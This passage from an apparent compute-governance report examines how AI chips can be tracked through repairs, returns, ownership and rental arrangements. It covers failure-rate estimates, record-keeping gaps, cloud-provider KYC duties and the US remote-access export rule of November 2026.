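The time a node spends out of the pool depends on the operator's methods as well as on the fault. In a randomised trial, Google's new diagnosis software cut the average time in the testing and repair loop by 18.3% for H100 machines and 16.1% for TPU machines, compared with its older hand-written rules. The H100 result comes from only 225 repairs and has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points, so the true reduction could easily be half as large. But the trial suggests that an auditor can't assume a normal repair time for one year or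 company will apply to another.

### Returns to the maker

According to the service manual for Nvidia's DGX GB200, customers can replace cache drives, power supplies and the modules that manage those power supplies themselves. For other parts, including GPUs, they have to ask Nvidia for instructions. To return any part, they need a return authorization (RMA) number from Nvidia, and they may install only the replacement Nvidia provides. Each proper return therefore leaves a record with both Nvidia and the operator.

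*Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry* (2026), a companion to the brief on chip failures, traces a faulty GPU through return and repair. Both briefs rely heavily on interviews that outsiders can't check, so their details are best treated as leads. According to the companion brief, Nvidia first checks the serial number and the warranty. Customers with the right contract get a replacement first and then have ten days to return the faulty unit. Contractors such as Foxconn and Wistron diagnose it and repair it if they can. A repaired unit goes into Nvidia's stock of spares and then to the next customer who needs one, so the operator that returned it may never get it back.

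*Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* cites an Nvidia employee as saying that the company can repair only about 60 of every 100 returned units. Most repairs are to the circuit board, connectors and power supply around the chip. In a modern accelerator, the memory stacks are bonded into the same package as the processor, so if one stack fails, the whole package usually has to be scrapped.

Data-centre staff may also have to wait before replacing a faulty chip. At large companies, they need permission from the team whose jobs run on a rack before they can shut it down, and that team may prefer to wait until the chip fails completely. The replacement can then sit in its box for weeks or months while the faulty chip is still in use.

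### How often nodes and chips fail

Many failure estimates come from the Llama 3 training run that Meta described in 2024. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* reports that the run used 16,384 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware caused roughly 78% of them. Most of these interruptions required a restart, but the figures don't show how many chips Meta then removed.

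Dividing failures by node-days (one node running for one day) makes it possible to compare the Llama 3 run with the research clusters. The Llama 3 rate in the table assumes eight GPUs per node and counts only interruptions caused by hardware.

| Cluster | Chips | Period | Failures per 1,000 node-days | Failures a day at the same rate in 12,500 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | about 3.3 | 41 |
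| Meta's general research cluster | about 16,000 A100s | 11 months | 6.50 | 81 |
| Meta's computer-vision cluster | about 8,000 A100s | 11 months | 2.34 | 29 |

For the research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues counted jobs on more than 128 GPUs that failed because a node went down or because of a serious health alarm. The two clusters have the same design, but one had almost three times the failure rate of the other and also had its GPUs swapped about three times as often. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that its jobs worked the GPUs harder. At that cluster's failure rate, the hypothetical site would have a failure every 18 minutes. Wen and colleagues cite 15 to 18 minutes for clusters of 100,000 GPUs, but one of their two sources is the paper by Kokolis and colleagues, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

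The failure rate also varied over time, ranging from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days within a year on the general research cluster. A faulty driver caused one wave of failures, and bad network links on a handful of nodes caused another. Some increases appeared only because Meta had added a health check that detected faults that had probably been there all along.

None of these figures is the share of chips that an operator removes each year. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* puts the failure rate of data-centre GPUs at about 9% a year and attributes this to the Llama 3 run. The brief doesn't show the calculation, but its numbers do lead there. It blames faulty GPUs for 30.1% of the interruptions and their memory for 17.2%:

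466 × (0.301 + 0.172) ≈ 220 interruptions

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9.1% a year

So the 9% is a rate of interrupted jobs. It overstates the removal rate if some of the chips worked again after a restart or if one bad chip stopped the run several times, and understates it if Meta also removed chips that failed a routine test without interrupting the run.

The research clusters allow a rough check of the 9% figure. If GPUs caused 28.2% of all node failures, as they did for the lemon nodes, and each of those failures meant losing one GPU, the general cluster would lose about 8% of its GPUs a year and the vision cluster about 3%. This can't confirm the 9%, because lemon nodes are unusual by definition and A100s are older than H100s, but it makes a figure between 3% and 9% plausible.

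### The repair example

At 9% a year, the hypothetical site removes 9,000 of its 100,000 chips annually, or about 25 a day. If each chip is away for 30 days, an average of about 740 chips are away at any time (9,000 / 365 × 30). The table shows the results for other removal rates and times away.

| Chips removed per year | Away for 7 days | Away for 30 days | Away for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (3%) | 58 | 247 | 740 |
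| 9,000 (9%) | 173 | 740 | 2,219 |
| 18,000 (18%) | 345 | 1,479 | 4,438 |

The 30 days are also an assumption. *Reverse Supply Chains* estimates that transport takes one to three days to a repair centre in the same country and 7 to 14 days to one in Asia or Mexico. Diagnosis and repair take days to weeks, as does returning the chip to the stock of spares. A chip sent abroad and back would spend two to four weeks in transit alone, so 30 days would be fast for the whole repair.

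If Nvidia sends replacements in advance, the site holds too many chips instead of too few. If it receives all 9,000 replacements first and takes the full ten days to return each faulty chip, it holds about 247 extra chips on average, and more if replacements wait in their boxes for permission. An inspector who expected 740 missing chips and found 247 extra might suspect an error, but both counts are consistent with the same failure rate.

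Far more chips are out of the training pool but still on site. When a node fails, all eight of its chips leave the pool, whatever the fault. With 81 failures a day, the site has about 650 chips in unavailable nodes if the average repair takes one day, and about 4,550 if it takes a week. Microsoft reports that 95% of the nodes in its large fleets are in service, according to *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*. At that rate, the hypothetical site would have 5,000 chips out of service, as many as in one of the small covert sites that worry Scher and Thiergart. An operator hiding a training run might do better to label healthy nodes as broken than to ship chips off site.

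Diverting chips under cover of repair would be slow at a single site. If 5% of the 9,000 annual returns were false, the operator would divert 450 chips a year and need 11 years to collect 5,000. With ten such sites, it would need little more than one year. An inspector could hardly detect this from the number of chips away at any moment, because 450 false returns a year would add only 37 chips to the usual 740 if the operator recorded each as back after 30 days. The inspector would have to trace what happened to each chip removed.

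### Where the counts go wrong

In the book-stock balance, a chip sent for repair is a shipment and its replacement is a receipt. That works if each record covers one chip, but technicians often move larger units. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024), an account of a visit sponsored by the server maker Supermicro, describes trays that each hold eight H100s and can be pulled out for service while the rest of the system stays in the rack. If an operator returned the whole eight-chip board for each faulty GPU, and every fault hit a different board, the 9,000 faults would send 72,000 chips out of the building each year, and about 5,900 would be away at any time. This is an upper limit, but it shows why a log has to record whether "one GPU assembly" contains one chip or eight.

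Kokolis and colleagues expect that with Nvidia's GB200, operators will repair whole racks instead of servers. A GB200 rack has 72 GPUs, so one log entry could then cover as many chips as nine eight-GPU servers.

A GPU board has its own serial number, and so does each GPU on it. If a repair shop replaces one GPU and the board keeps its label, a registry that records only the board's number will miss the exchange. A node can also appear to be a different machine while keeping all its chips, for example if a technician replaces a network card and the node shows up under a new network address. Similarly, Nvidia's manual requires anyone who replaces the module that manages the power supplies to note the new module's network address and give it to the system administrator. If they forget, the inventory will still list the old module's address.

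Spares are easy to count twice. When a standby node replaces a broken one, it moves from the list of spares to the training pool. If the operator updates the two lists at different times, the node may appear on both or neither. A replacement chip that arrives before the faulty one is returned can also be counted twice, because the operator may add it to its stock while Nvidia may still list it as a spare. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* reports that Nvidia also remains the owner of expensive parts while a contractor holds them at its factory.

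A chip in transit may not appear in anyone's stock records, because the operator has shipped it, the repair centre hasn't received it, and the carrier knows only that it has a box. One Nvidia employee complained in an interview for *Reverse Supply Chains* that returns sometimes wait two to five days for the carrier in the warehouse of the company that built the rack. If the 9,000 returned chips each spent 14 days on the way to a repair centre, about 345 would be in transit on an average day.

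Scrapped chips are harder to trace than chips in transit because they never come back. If Nvidia can't repair 40% of returned units, the site's 9,000 returns a year would lead to 3,600 scrapped chips. Someone could sell a working chip and list it as scrap. Grunewald and Fist's draft reporting rule would not catch this because it leaves out destroyed chips.

### What a removal record needs

An outsider could follow a removed chip if the operator kept one record per removal and closed it only when the chip came back, went permanently to someone else or was scrapped. Google's repair data are already partly in this form. For each machine, they contain a series of failed tests and repairs that ends with a passed test. But because the data track machines rather than individual chips, a series can end while a GPU removed from the machine is still being shipped to Taiwan.

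The table gives a fuller record. Its last column shows which parts come from existing practice or Grunewald and Fist's draft and which are inferences from the accounting problems.

| Field | What the record should contain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number of every accelerator removed, and of its board, node and slot | The draft asks for a tamper-resistant serial number; the link to board, node and slot is an inference |
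| Time | When the node left scheduling, when the part left the rack, when it changed hands and when the case closed | Schedulers log the first; the draft asks for the start and end of a transfer; the other times are inferences |
| Reason | The failed test, its result and the repairs already tried | Google already collects this |
| Custodian | Who holds the part at each stage, and who owns it | The draft asks for the new owner and the operator of the new site; naming carriers and repair shops is an inference |
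| Destination | Address of the repair centre or recycler, and the RMA number | Nvidia issues the number; the draft asks for the address |
| Outcome | Return, replacement or scrapping, with the serial number of any replacement | Inference |

The most useful part of this record is the link between an old serial number and its replacement. An inspector can use it to check that one chip came in for each that went out, and can look up the old number later. If a chip that an operator returned as faulty in March is training a model in another country in June, Nvidia may have repaired it and sent it to another customer as a spare. Nvidia's record should then show both the repair and the second shipment. If it shows neither, someone has diverted the chip.

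A record of this kind would take little extra work for chips that go back to Nvidia, because the operator has to supply the serial number anyway. Repairs on site are more numerous and would add more work, but few of them need a full record. If a technician reseats a cable and the node returns to the pool with the same eight GPUs, the node's normal log is enough.

### Why the operator's log is weak evidence on its own

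An operator could use the log to hide an undeclared job, because it writes the log, controls the computers that store it and decides what counts as a fault. To run such a job on 100 nodes, it could mark them as out of service in the scheduler, enter "memory errors" as the reason and start the job outside the scheduler. To an inspector reading the log, the entries would look like ordinary repairs.

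Honest logs also contain errors. Wen and colleagues mention repairs that technicians recorded wrongly, and cases in which they reseated several parts at once, so nobody could tell which was faulty. Google's engineers designed their software to cope with such errors. They are harder for an inspector to deal with, because any of them might be a deliberate false entry that the operator explains as a mistake.

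Outsiders who knew the normal failure rate could use statistics to detect false returns. If they expected 9,000 independent removals in a year, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 200, so the 450 false returns in the example would stand out. But failure rates differed by a factor of about three between two Meta clusters of the same design, and one cluster's rate varied sevenfold within a year. An operator with 9,450 removals could blame the excess on jobs that were hard on the hardware or on a new health check. Both causes are common and hard to rule out from outside.

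The logs are also hard to obtain. Google says security and confidentiality prevent it from releasing its fault logs and maintenance records. Visitors can't easily check a log against the machines either. When Kennedy toured Colossus with special approval from Elon Musk, he couldn't open a GPU server because the servers were running training jobs.

Some of these weaknesses have technical remedies. An operator could give an inspector a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The operator could then keep the log private until there was a dispute, but couldn't rewrite old entries unnoticed. This wouldn't stop it from writing a false entry. Seals and cameras could confirm that a tray came out of its rack at the logged time. A monitoring service run by the chipmaker, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, could hold a copy of some of the data outside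 the operator's control.

Comparing the operator's log with other companies' records is probably the better test. If a chip was really returned, Nvidia should have a return merchandise authorization (RMA) number, the carrier should have a shipping record, and the repair centre should have a diagnosis, all with the same serial number and consistent dates. To fake a return, the operator would need help from those companies or would have to send in a chip that was actually broken. The comparison also catches honest mistakes, such as one company counting a board as one unit and another counting it as eight.

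It is doubtful that this would work well today. According to the two briefs, Nvidia's customers fill in return forms by hand, its contractors track repairs in spreadsheets, and staff manually pass data between separate systems for support tickets, spare parts and shipping. Nvidia is trying to automate much of this for its own reasons, mainly cost.

The comparison misses chips that never go back to the maker. Export controls rule out normal returns for restricted chips in China, and a repair trade has grown up there instead. *Reverse Supply Chains*, citing Tom's Hardware, describes about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen that repair A100s and H100s for $1,400 to $2,800 each, with some handling up to 500 a month. A smuggled chip can therefore fail, be repaired and return to use without Nvidia recording the failure or the repair.

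## Developer-owned clusters and rented cloud capacity: records of control

Sale records and repair logs identify chips, but they may not show which company runs jobs on them. That company may own nothing at the site and never send anyone there. To identify it, an outsider needs contracts, invoices and the results of sellers' checks on their customers.

### Five roles at one site

Five parties can share control of a cluster:

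- The chip owner has legal title to the accelerators.
- The building owner supplies space, power and cooling.
- The operator installs the software, replaces faulty parts and decides which nodes are available.
- The tenant rents computing capacity and sends in the jobs.
- The user of the output benefits from the work, for example by receiving a model that the tenant trained for it.

A developer that owns both its cluster and its building fills nearly all of these roles itself. At the other extreme, an investment fund could buy the hypothetical site's 100,000 H100s, put them in a colocation building and hire a cloud company to run them. The cloud company could then rent them to a start-up that trains a model for a client in another country. If an inspector asked who controls the chips, the fund, the colocation provider, the cloud company, the start-up and the client could each truthfully give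 a different answer.

US regulators have recognised this division. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that it never enforced. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS redesigned its programme for pre-approved data centres to allow for cases where different parties own the building, guard it, own the chips, manage digital security and use the computing power. The two security roles also matter for tracking, because a guard sees what leaves the building and whoever manages the accounts knows who can log in.

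### Records under four arrangements

Developers mainly get computing power by owning a cluster, leasing a whole site, renting complete servers ("bare metal") or renting virtual machines. A bare-metal customer has each server to itself and usually installs its own software. With virtual machines, the provider's software divides each server into parts that behave like separate computers, so several customers can share one server.

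The table shows who would normally hold each kind of record, inferred from who runs the machines and who pays for them. Individual contracts may differ.

| Arrangement | Location | Repairs | Billing | Workloads | Who could falsify records unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-owned cluster | Developer; the seller has the delivery address | Developer; the maker, for returned parts | Internal budgets, if anything | Developer | Developer, for everything except sales and returns |
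| Whole site leased to one developer | Chip owner | Operator; the tenant logs failed nodes | Owner and tenant, often as a fixed charge | Tenant | Tenant, for workloads; owner, for location |
| Bare-metal rental | Provider | Provider; the tenant logs failed nodes | Provider and tenant, by server and time | Tenant; the provider can measure power and network traffic | Tenant, for the purpose of a job; provider, for servers it hasn't rented out |
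| Shared virtual machines | Provider | Provider | Provider and each customer, by machine type and time | Provider knows whose job ran where; the customer knows what the job was | Provider, by reporting one customer's hours under another's name |

A record is harder to falsify if two companies with different interests each hold a copy. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 bare-metal nodes for 30 days, or 720,000 node-hours. If the provider tells a regulator that it sold only 600,000, the customer's invoice will show the higher figure. The provider also has no commercial reason to bill for less than it delivered. However, if both companies want to hide the job, they can agree on a false invoice.

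Secretly using nodes by listing them as broken is also harder when the nodes are rented. A provider that listed 100 healthy nodes as broken would have to take them from a paying tenant, whose own scheduler would show the loss. A developer-owned cluster has no tenant to notice this, and a cloud provider could avoid detection by a tenant if it used nodes it hadn't rented out.

Invoices for a whole site may contain very little information about how the tenant uses it. Under hourly billing, the charge rises with the number of servers rented, but under a fixed commitment, the tenant pays the same whether the chips are training a model, answering users' questions or sitting idle.

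With shared virtual machines, each customer sees only its own bill. A regulator would have to collect every customer's bill, add the hours when nodes were idle or broken, and compare the total with the site's capacity, which is 300,000 node-hours a day for 12,500 nodes. Frontier training needs whole servers on a fast network, so shared machines matter less for large runs than for restricted customers who want modest capacity.

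### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That would be more than 10 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents. Google owns the most, around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022 according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that is its own TPUs.

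These figures are estimates because no public register of owners exists. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI divides that half between named companies using analysts' estimates, which it checks against the companies' spending on equipment. An error in the analysts' split would change individual companies' shares more than the total for all five.

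The remaining 29% would be over four million H100-equivalents. Some of it belongs to smaller cloud companies and Chinese buyers that Epoch AI can name, but Epoch AI lists a significant minority of the world's compute as "Other". A register of only the five largest owners would therefore be a good start for domestic rules, but it would be a poor start for an international agreement because the compute it left out could easily include a covert site of 5,000 chips.

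Ownership figures also leave out most companies that train frontier models because, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rely on other companies' hardware. Until SpaceX bought it in February 2026, xAI was the only major company focused on AI development that owned most of its compute. In September 2026 Epoch AI started a separate database of chip use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the database, which estimates how much capacity OpenAI and four other developers have for research, training and inference.

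One developer's compute can be spread over many owners. In May 2026 Anthropic listed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon, 5 gigawatts with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a $50 billion investment in infrastructure with the cloud company Fluidstack. Two of these figures are in units of power and two are in dollars, so nobody can add them directly. The agreements are also commitments, and much of the hardware didn't exist yet. The Google and Broadcom capacity, for example, starts to arrive in 2027.

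### Colossus 1: a new user for the same chips

Colossus 1, the Tennessee data centre where xAI trained its Grok models, changed hands twice in early 2026, and neither change required moving any chips. SpaceX acquired xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary in February, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. On 6 May, Anthropic announced an agreement with SpaceX to use all of the site's capacity, which Anthropic put at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported the same figures and added that xAI would continue to work at Colossus 2, a separate supercomputer.

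The announced number of chips fits the think tank IFP's count of about 230,000 at Colossus in June 2025. Rounded totals can't prove that every chip stayed in its rack, but the deal was for the use of an existing site, and neither company had a reason to replace the hardware first.

A registry of each chip's legal owner and address might have needed no update for either event. In February xAI's parent company changed, but xAI itself could remain the registered owner. In May the tenant changed, which the registry would not have recorded. Grunewald and Fist's draft reporting rule excludes leases, so it would not have applied to this one even if the site had been abroad. Counting the racks or checking each chip's location would have given the same result in April and June.

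The site's new purpose was easier to learn from the companies than from the hardware. Anthropic said the capacity would directly benefit subscribers to its Claude models, which suggests inference. According to ActuIA, Anthropic intends to use the GPUs mainly for inference and has committed to the capacity for 36 months. But Nvidia GPUs can also be used for training, and Anthropic also trains models on Nvidia GPUs. A regulator who wanted to know about training at the site in 2027 would need Anthropic's workload records.

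SpaceX presumably has the lease, the electricity bills and a list of the equipment. Anthropic's announcement did not say who would operate and repair the servers, so it is unclear which of the two companies holds the repair log. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, so SpaceX would have little reason to hide a breach by Anthropic, and Anthropic has good reason to keep details of its computing jobs from SpaceX.

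### Cloud providers as record keepers and verifiers

Banks have to check their customers' identities, keep records and act against illegal payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for companies that provide computing power. These companies would keep records of large customers' use and verify who those customers are and what broad kind of work they do. Providers would also protect models from theft and, in some cases, cut off a customer that broke the rules.

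The proposal mostly relies on billing and usage data that providers already have and can use to estimate how much compute a job consumed. Heim and colleagues think providers could also distinguish large-scale training from inference without reading the customer's code or data, but do not think providers could currently verify what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation, without seeing the code or data.

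An estimate of training compute based only on billing data can be far off, because invoices are in hours, while thresholds such as the EU's are set in operations. ActuIA reports that xAI's Grok training used only 11% of its chips' theoretical speed. At that rate, the hypothetical site would need almost 11 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, compared with three days at 40%. A regulator with only the invoice could tell that a ten-day run on all 100,000 chips was large, but not whether it had crossed the threshold.

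Heim and colleagues' main practical argument is that few providers have enough hardware for frontier training, far fewer than there are banks, and each typically serves several AI companies. Providers could ignore customers below a high level of use, which would spare individuals and small firms. They could also keep most records private until an authority had legal grounds to request them, and report unprompted only on very large training runs. Heim and colleagues see oversight through providers as more flexible than export controls because a provider can end a rental, but a government can't easily recover an exported chip.

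Governments have pursued know-your-customer (KYC) checks more than any other part of this scheme. The provider establishes who the customer is and who owns or controls it, so that a restricted company can't rent under another name. The checks also link the billed hours to a real company, which gives investigators somewhere to start after an incident.

A customer can keep any one provider's records from showing its total compute use by splitting the work among several providers. Anthropic's agreements in 2026 involved at least five suppliers, counting SpaceX. Each could keep perfect records and still not know how much compute went into one model. A regulator would need the developer's help to combine the suppliers' figures and identify which jobs were for the same model. Heim and colleagues also concede that customers may disguise their workloads or move to countries with weaker rules.

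KYC checks are weakest when the provider wants the forbidden business. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose imported chips Nvidia couldn't fully account for, sold Chinese companies remote access to chips. If that is true, Megaspeed already knew who its customers were, and regulators relying on its checks would have learned nothing from them.

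### Developers with no independent provider

Heim and colleagues anticipated that a developer might escape the rules by calling its use of compute internal. They would apply the same duties to a company that owns its clusters, whether or not it describes itself as its own customer. A regulator could then require Meta to report its own training run, just as it would require Microsoft to report a cloud customer's.

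This brings owned clusters under the law, but it doesn't create an independent record of how they are used. When a developer rents capacity, its figures can be checked against the provider's, but when it owns the cluster, the same company runs the job, writes the log and files the report. A KYC check adds almost nothing, because the owner's identity is already known. It would help only if the owner secretly let another company use the cluster, and then the owner would be the one running the check.

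How much independence is lost also depends on the owner. When xAI ran Colossus 1 for itself, it used Nvidia chips in servers from companies such as Supermicro. Nvidia and the server makers had records of sales and returns that an inspector could compare with xAI's. Google designs its own TPUs, runs them in its own data centres and trains its own models on them. By Epoch AI's estimates, these chips make up nearly a fifth of all AI compute sold since 2022 (three quarters of 25%). The foundry that made them could confirm how many it produced, and power companies could confirm that a site was busy, but neither could say what Google had trained.

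Renting compute doesn't guarantee that the cloud provider is independent of the developer. Heim and colleagues point to the close partnerships between OpenAI and Microsoft, and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. A provider with one enormous customer may be reluctant to report that customer. But the provider still has its own contracts, bills and employees, so an investigator can demand a second set of evidence. For a cluster without an outside provider, the closest substitute is an inspector with access to the site and its workload records.

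### Earlier US rules on cloud customers

The US government first sought these records in January 2021, when an executive order directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records on them. A second order, in October 2023, called for providers to also report when a foreign customer trained a highly capable model. The department published a proposed rule to carry out both orders in January 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the rule to domestic customers with very large workloads, because providers had no equivalent duty to identify US companies.

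The 2023 order required companies to report large computing clusters whether they rented them out or used them themselves. This would have covered developer-owned clusters, which customer checks miss. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before either this proposal or the one on customer checks had become a final rule.

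The Diffusion Rule, published a week before the revocation, would have required an export licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for allies and small orders. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it also warned suppliers about cloud companies that trained models for firms headquartered in China. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS called such training a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A red flag obliges the seller to ask questions, but BIS did not say that every such rental was illegal.

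Customer checks returned in January 2026, when the US set conditions for selling some chips to China itself. The Federal Register rule required the recipient to run rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. Exporters also had to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. For a few months, US rules on remote access were thus more explicit for chips in China than for chips in Malaysia used by Chinese companies.

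### The remote-access rule of November 2026

An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. It concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls them "covered companies".

A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The National Law Review translates this into 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The limit is 334 chips for Nvidia's B200 and 223 for the B300. The B300's speed at 4 bits raises its TPP, so a customer renting B300s reaches the limit with only about 500 H100-equivalents.

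This threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 758 H100s would take nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 operations. They would need less than 1 megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS had advised sellers to pay attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

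As worded, the limit also applies to capacity at a given time, not to total use over time. A covered company could rent 750 H100s for two years without exceeding the limit, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a week.

#### Counting customers and sites

The operator must add up the capacity of all its covered customers. Suppose the hypothetical site is in Norway and rents 400 H100s to one Chinese company, 300 to another and 100 to a Singapore firm with a Chinese parent. Each customer is below the limit, but their combined 800 chips exceed it. The next seller to ship advanced chips to the site needs a licence if it knows this.

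Moving some of these customers to another building may not help, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so a digital connection is enough. It is less clear how the rule applies if a covered company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and connects them itself. No provider would cross the limit alone, and each might not know about the other nine.

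BIS also relies on an older test from October 2023, which restricts exports of chips "for" an entity headquartered in China. It now interprets this test to cover exports to a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than 50% of the compute. The old and new tests can give different results, as these examples show.

| Data centre | H100s used by covered companies | More than 50% for one company? | Above 12,000,000 TPP? |
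|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600, all by one company | Yes | No |
| 1,600 H100s | 900, all by one company | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 H100s | 800, by three companies | No | Yes |
| 100,000 H100s | 700, by three companies | No | No |

Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that, shortly before the new rule, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. This requirement resembles the older test. If operators measure "business" in computing power, a site with 100,000 H100s could comply with Nvidia's instruction while giving 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the new limit.

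#### Checking the customer's customers

The rule makes the chip seller responsible for looking beyond its own buyer. The seller should obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and keep it for BIS. Those checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control of each customer. BIS included this requirement to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs, according to the National Law Review. If the data centre refuses to give enough information, the seller is presumed to know about a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt first.

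This gives sellers a strong reason to ask, which earlier US law did not. It works less well against lies, because a data centre that hides a Chinese customer can give the seller a complete file about a shell company, and the seller has few ways to discover this.

The rule also requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for covered entities, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A US start-up that rented 1,000 H100s in Thailand to train a model for a Chinese client could therefore cause a licensing problem for the data centre. To notice the problem, the data centre would have to know about the start-up's contract with its client. A bare-metal provider doesn't have that contract and can't directly see the job.

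An exception covers computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception depends on evidence of what the GPUs are running, since the same GPUs could train a language model.

#### When the use changes after delivery

A data centre may have no covered customers when its chips arrive but take some on a year later. BIS treats this change as a new transfer within the country, even though the chips don't move. Whoever has the chips then needs a licence, including an operator that took no part in importing them. According to Jones Day, suppliers must warn recipients about this obligation when they sell chips without a licence.

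A registry of owners and addresses does not record the arrival of a new tenant. BIS has made that event legally significant, but its rule does not create an automatic way to detect it. The operator's contracts and bills would show the new tenant, but the original chip seller is no longer involved and may have no reason to ask again until the operator wants more chips. A growing data centre will want more soon, so it is under more pressure to answer than one that has already bought everything it needs.

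Data centres that already served covered companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may face future export restrictions. BIS decides on applications case by case.

#### Five added countries and monthly reports

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high and may add others. The Vanguard USA reported that the US could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

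The exemption for US-headquartered recipients also covers companies with a US ultimate parent, and it depends on the exporter's monthly reports to BIS. National Law Review (2026) lists their contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product name, stock code and export-control category
- the TPP, quantity and transaction date

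These reports will give BIS a running total of deliveries to US companies in five countries, and that total could serve as the receipts in a book-stock balance. The list has no serial numbers, and the stock code is the same for every chip of a given model, so BIS can't use a report to identify a chip that later turns up in China. The reports cover hardware transactions, so a new tenant at an existing site needn't appear in them.

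The rule does not cover compute rented from data centres in the US because, as the National Law Review notes, chips installed there have not been exported. The lease of Colossus 1 would therefore not have required a licence, whoever the tenant was, although the site has about 360 times the limit. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 800 H100s in Malaysia without causing its provider a licensing problem could still rent them in Tennessee under this rule, though other sanctions might prevent it.

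### The dispute over legal authority and cost

BIS clearly has power over the export of goods, but whether renting out their computing power counts as an export is disputed. BIS itself had advised companies that providing computational capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS's support for it suggests that the agency was unsure whether its existing powers covered remote access.

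The government can answer that most of the rule still concerns goods. BIS requires a licence to ship a chip, and it considers the buyer's plans, as it has long done with other controlled products. This argument works fairly well for new exports but is weaker when an operator that already has its chips signs a new customer, because that counts as a "transfer" even though no goods change hands. WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift.

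Even more contentiously, BIS maintains that chips for a data centre used mainly by a covered company have needed a licence since 2023, and it encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review objects that the 2023 text never expressly mentioned rented computing power, and that many companies had acted as if renting was legal. Morrison Foerster calls the claims significant but contestable. Companies that don't disclose old rentals risk penalties, but those that do may be admitting to something a court would later find lawful.

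WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement inside the government. In its announcement, BIS (2026) stated, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

The industry's best-known objections, from January 2025, were to the Diffusion Rule. Ken Glueck, a vice-president at Oracle, predicted that it would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80% and hand it to Chinese competitors, according to Dealbreaker's *White House Tries to Tighten AI Export Controls Amidst Industry Outrage* (2025). Nvidia complained of a "regulatory morass", and the Semiconductor Industry Association said it was deeply disappointed. The new rule formally abolishes the worldwide licence and the limits on each country that caused much of this opposition. The complaint about lost markets is therefore weaker now, although it still applies to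 the five added countries and to data centres with many Chinese customers.

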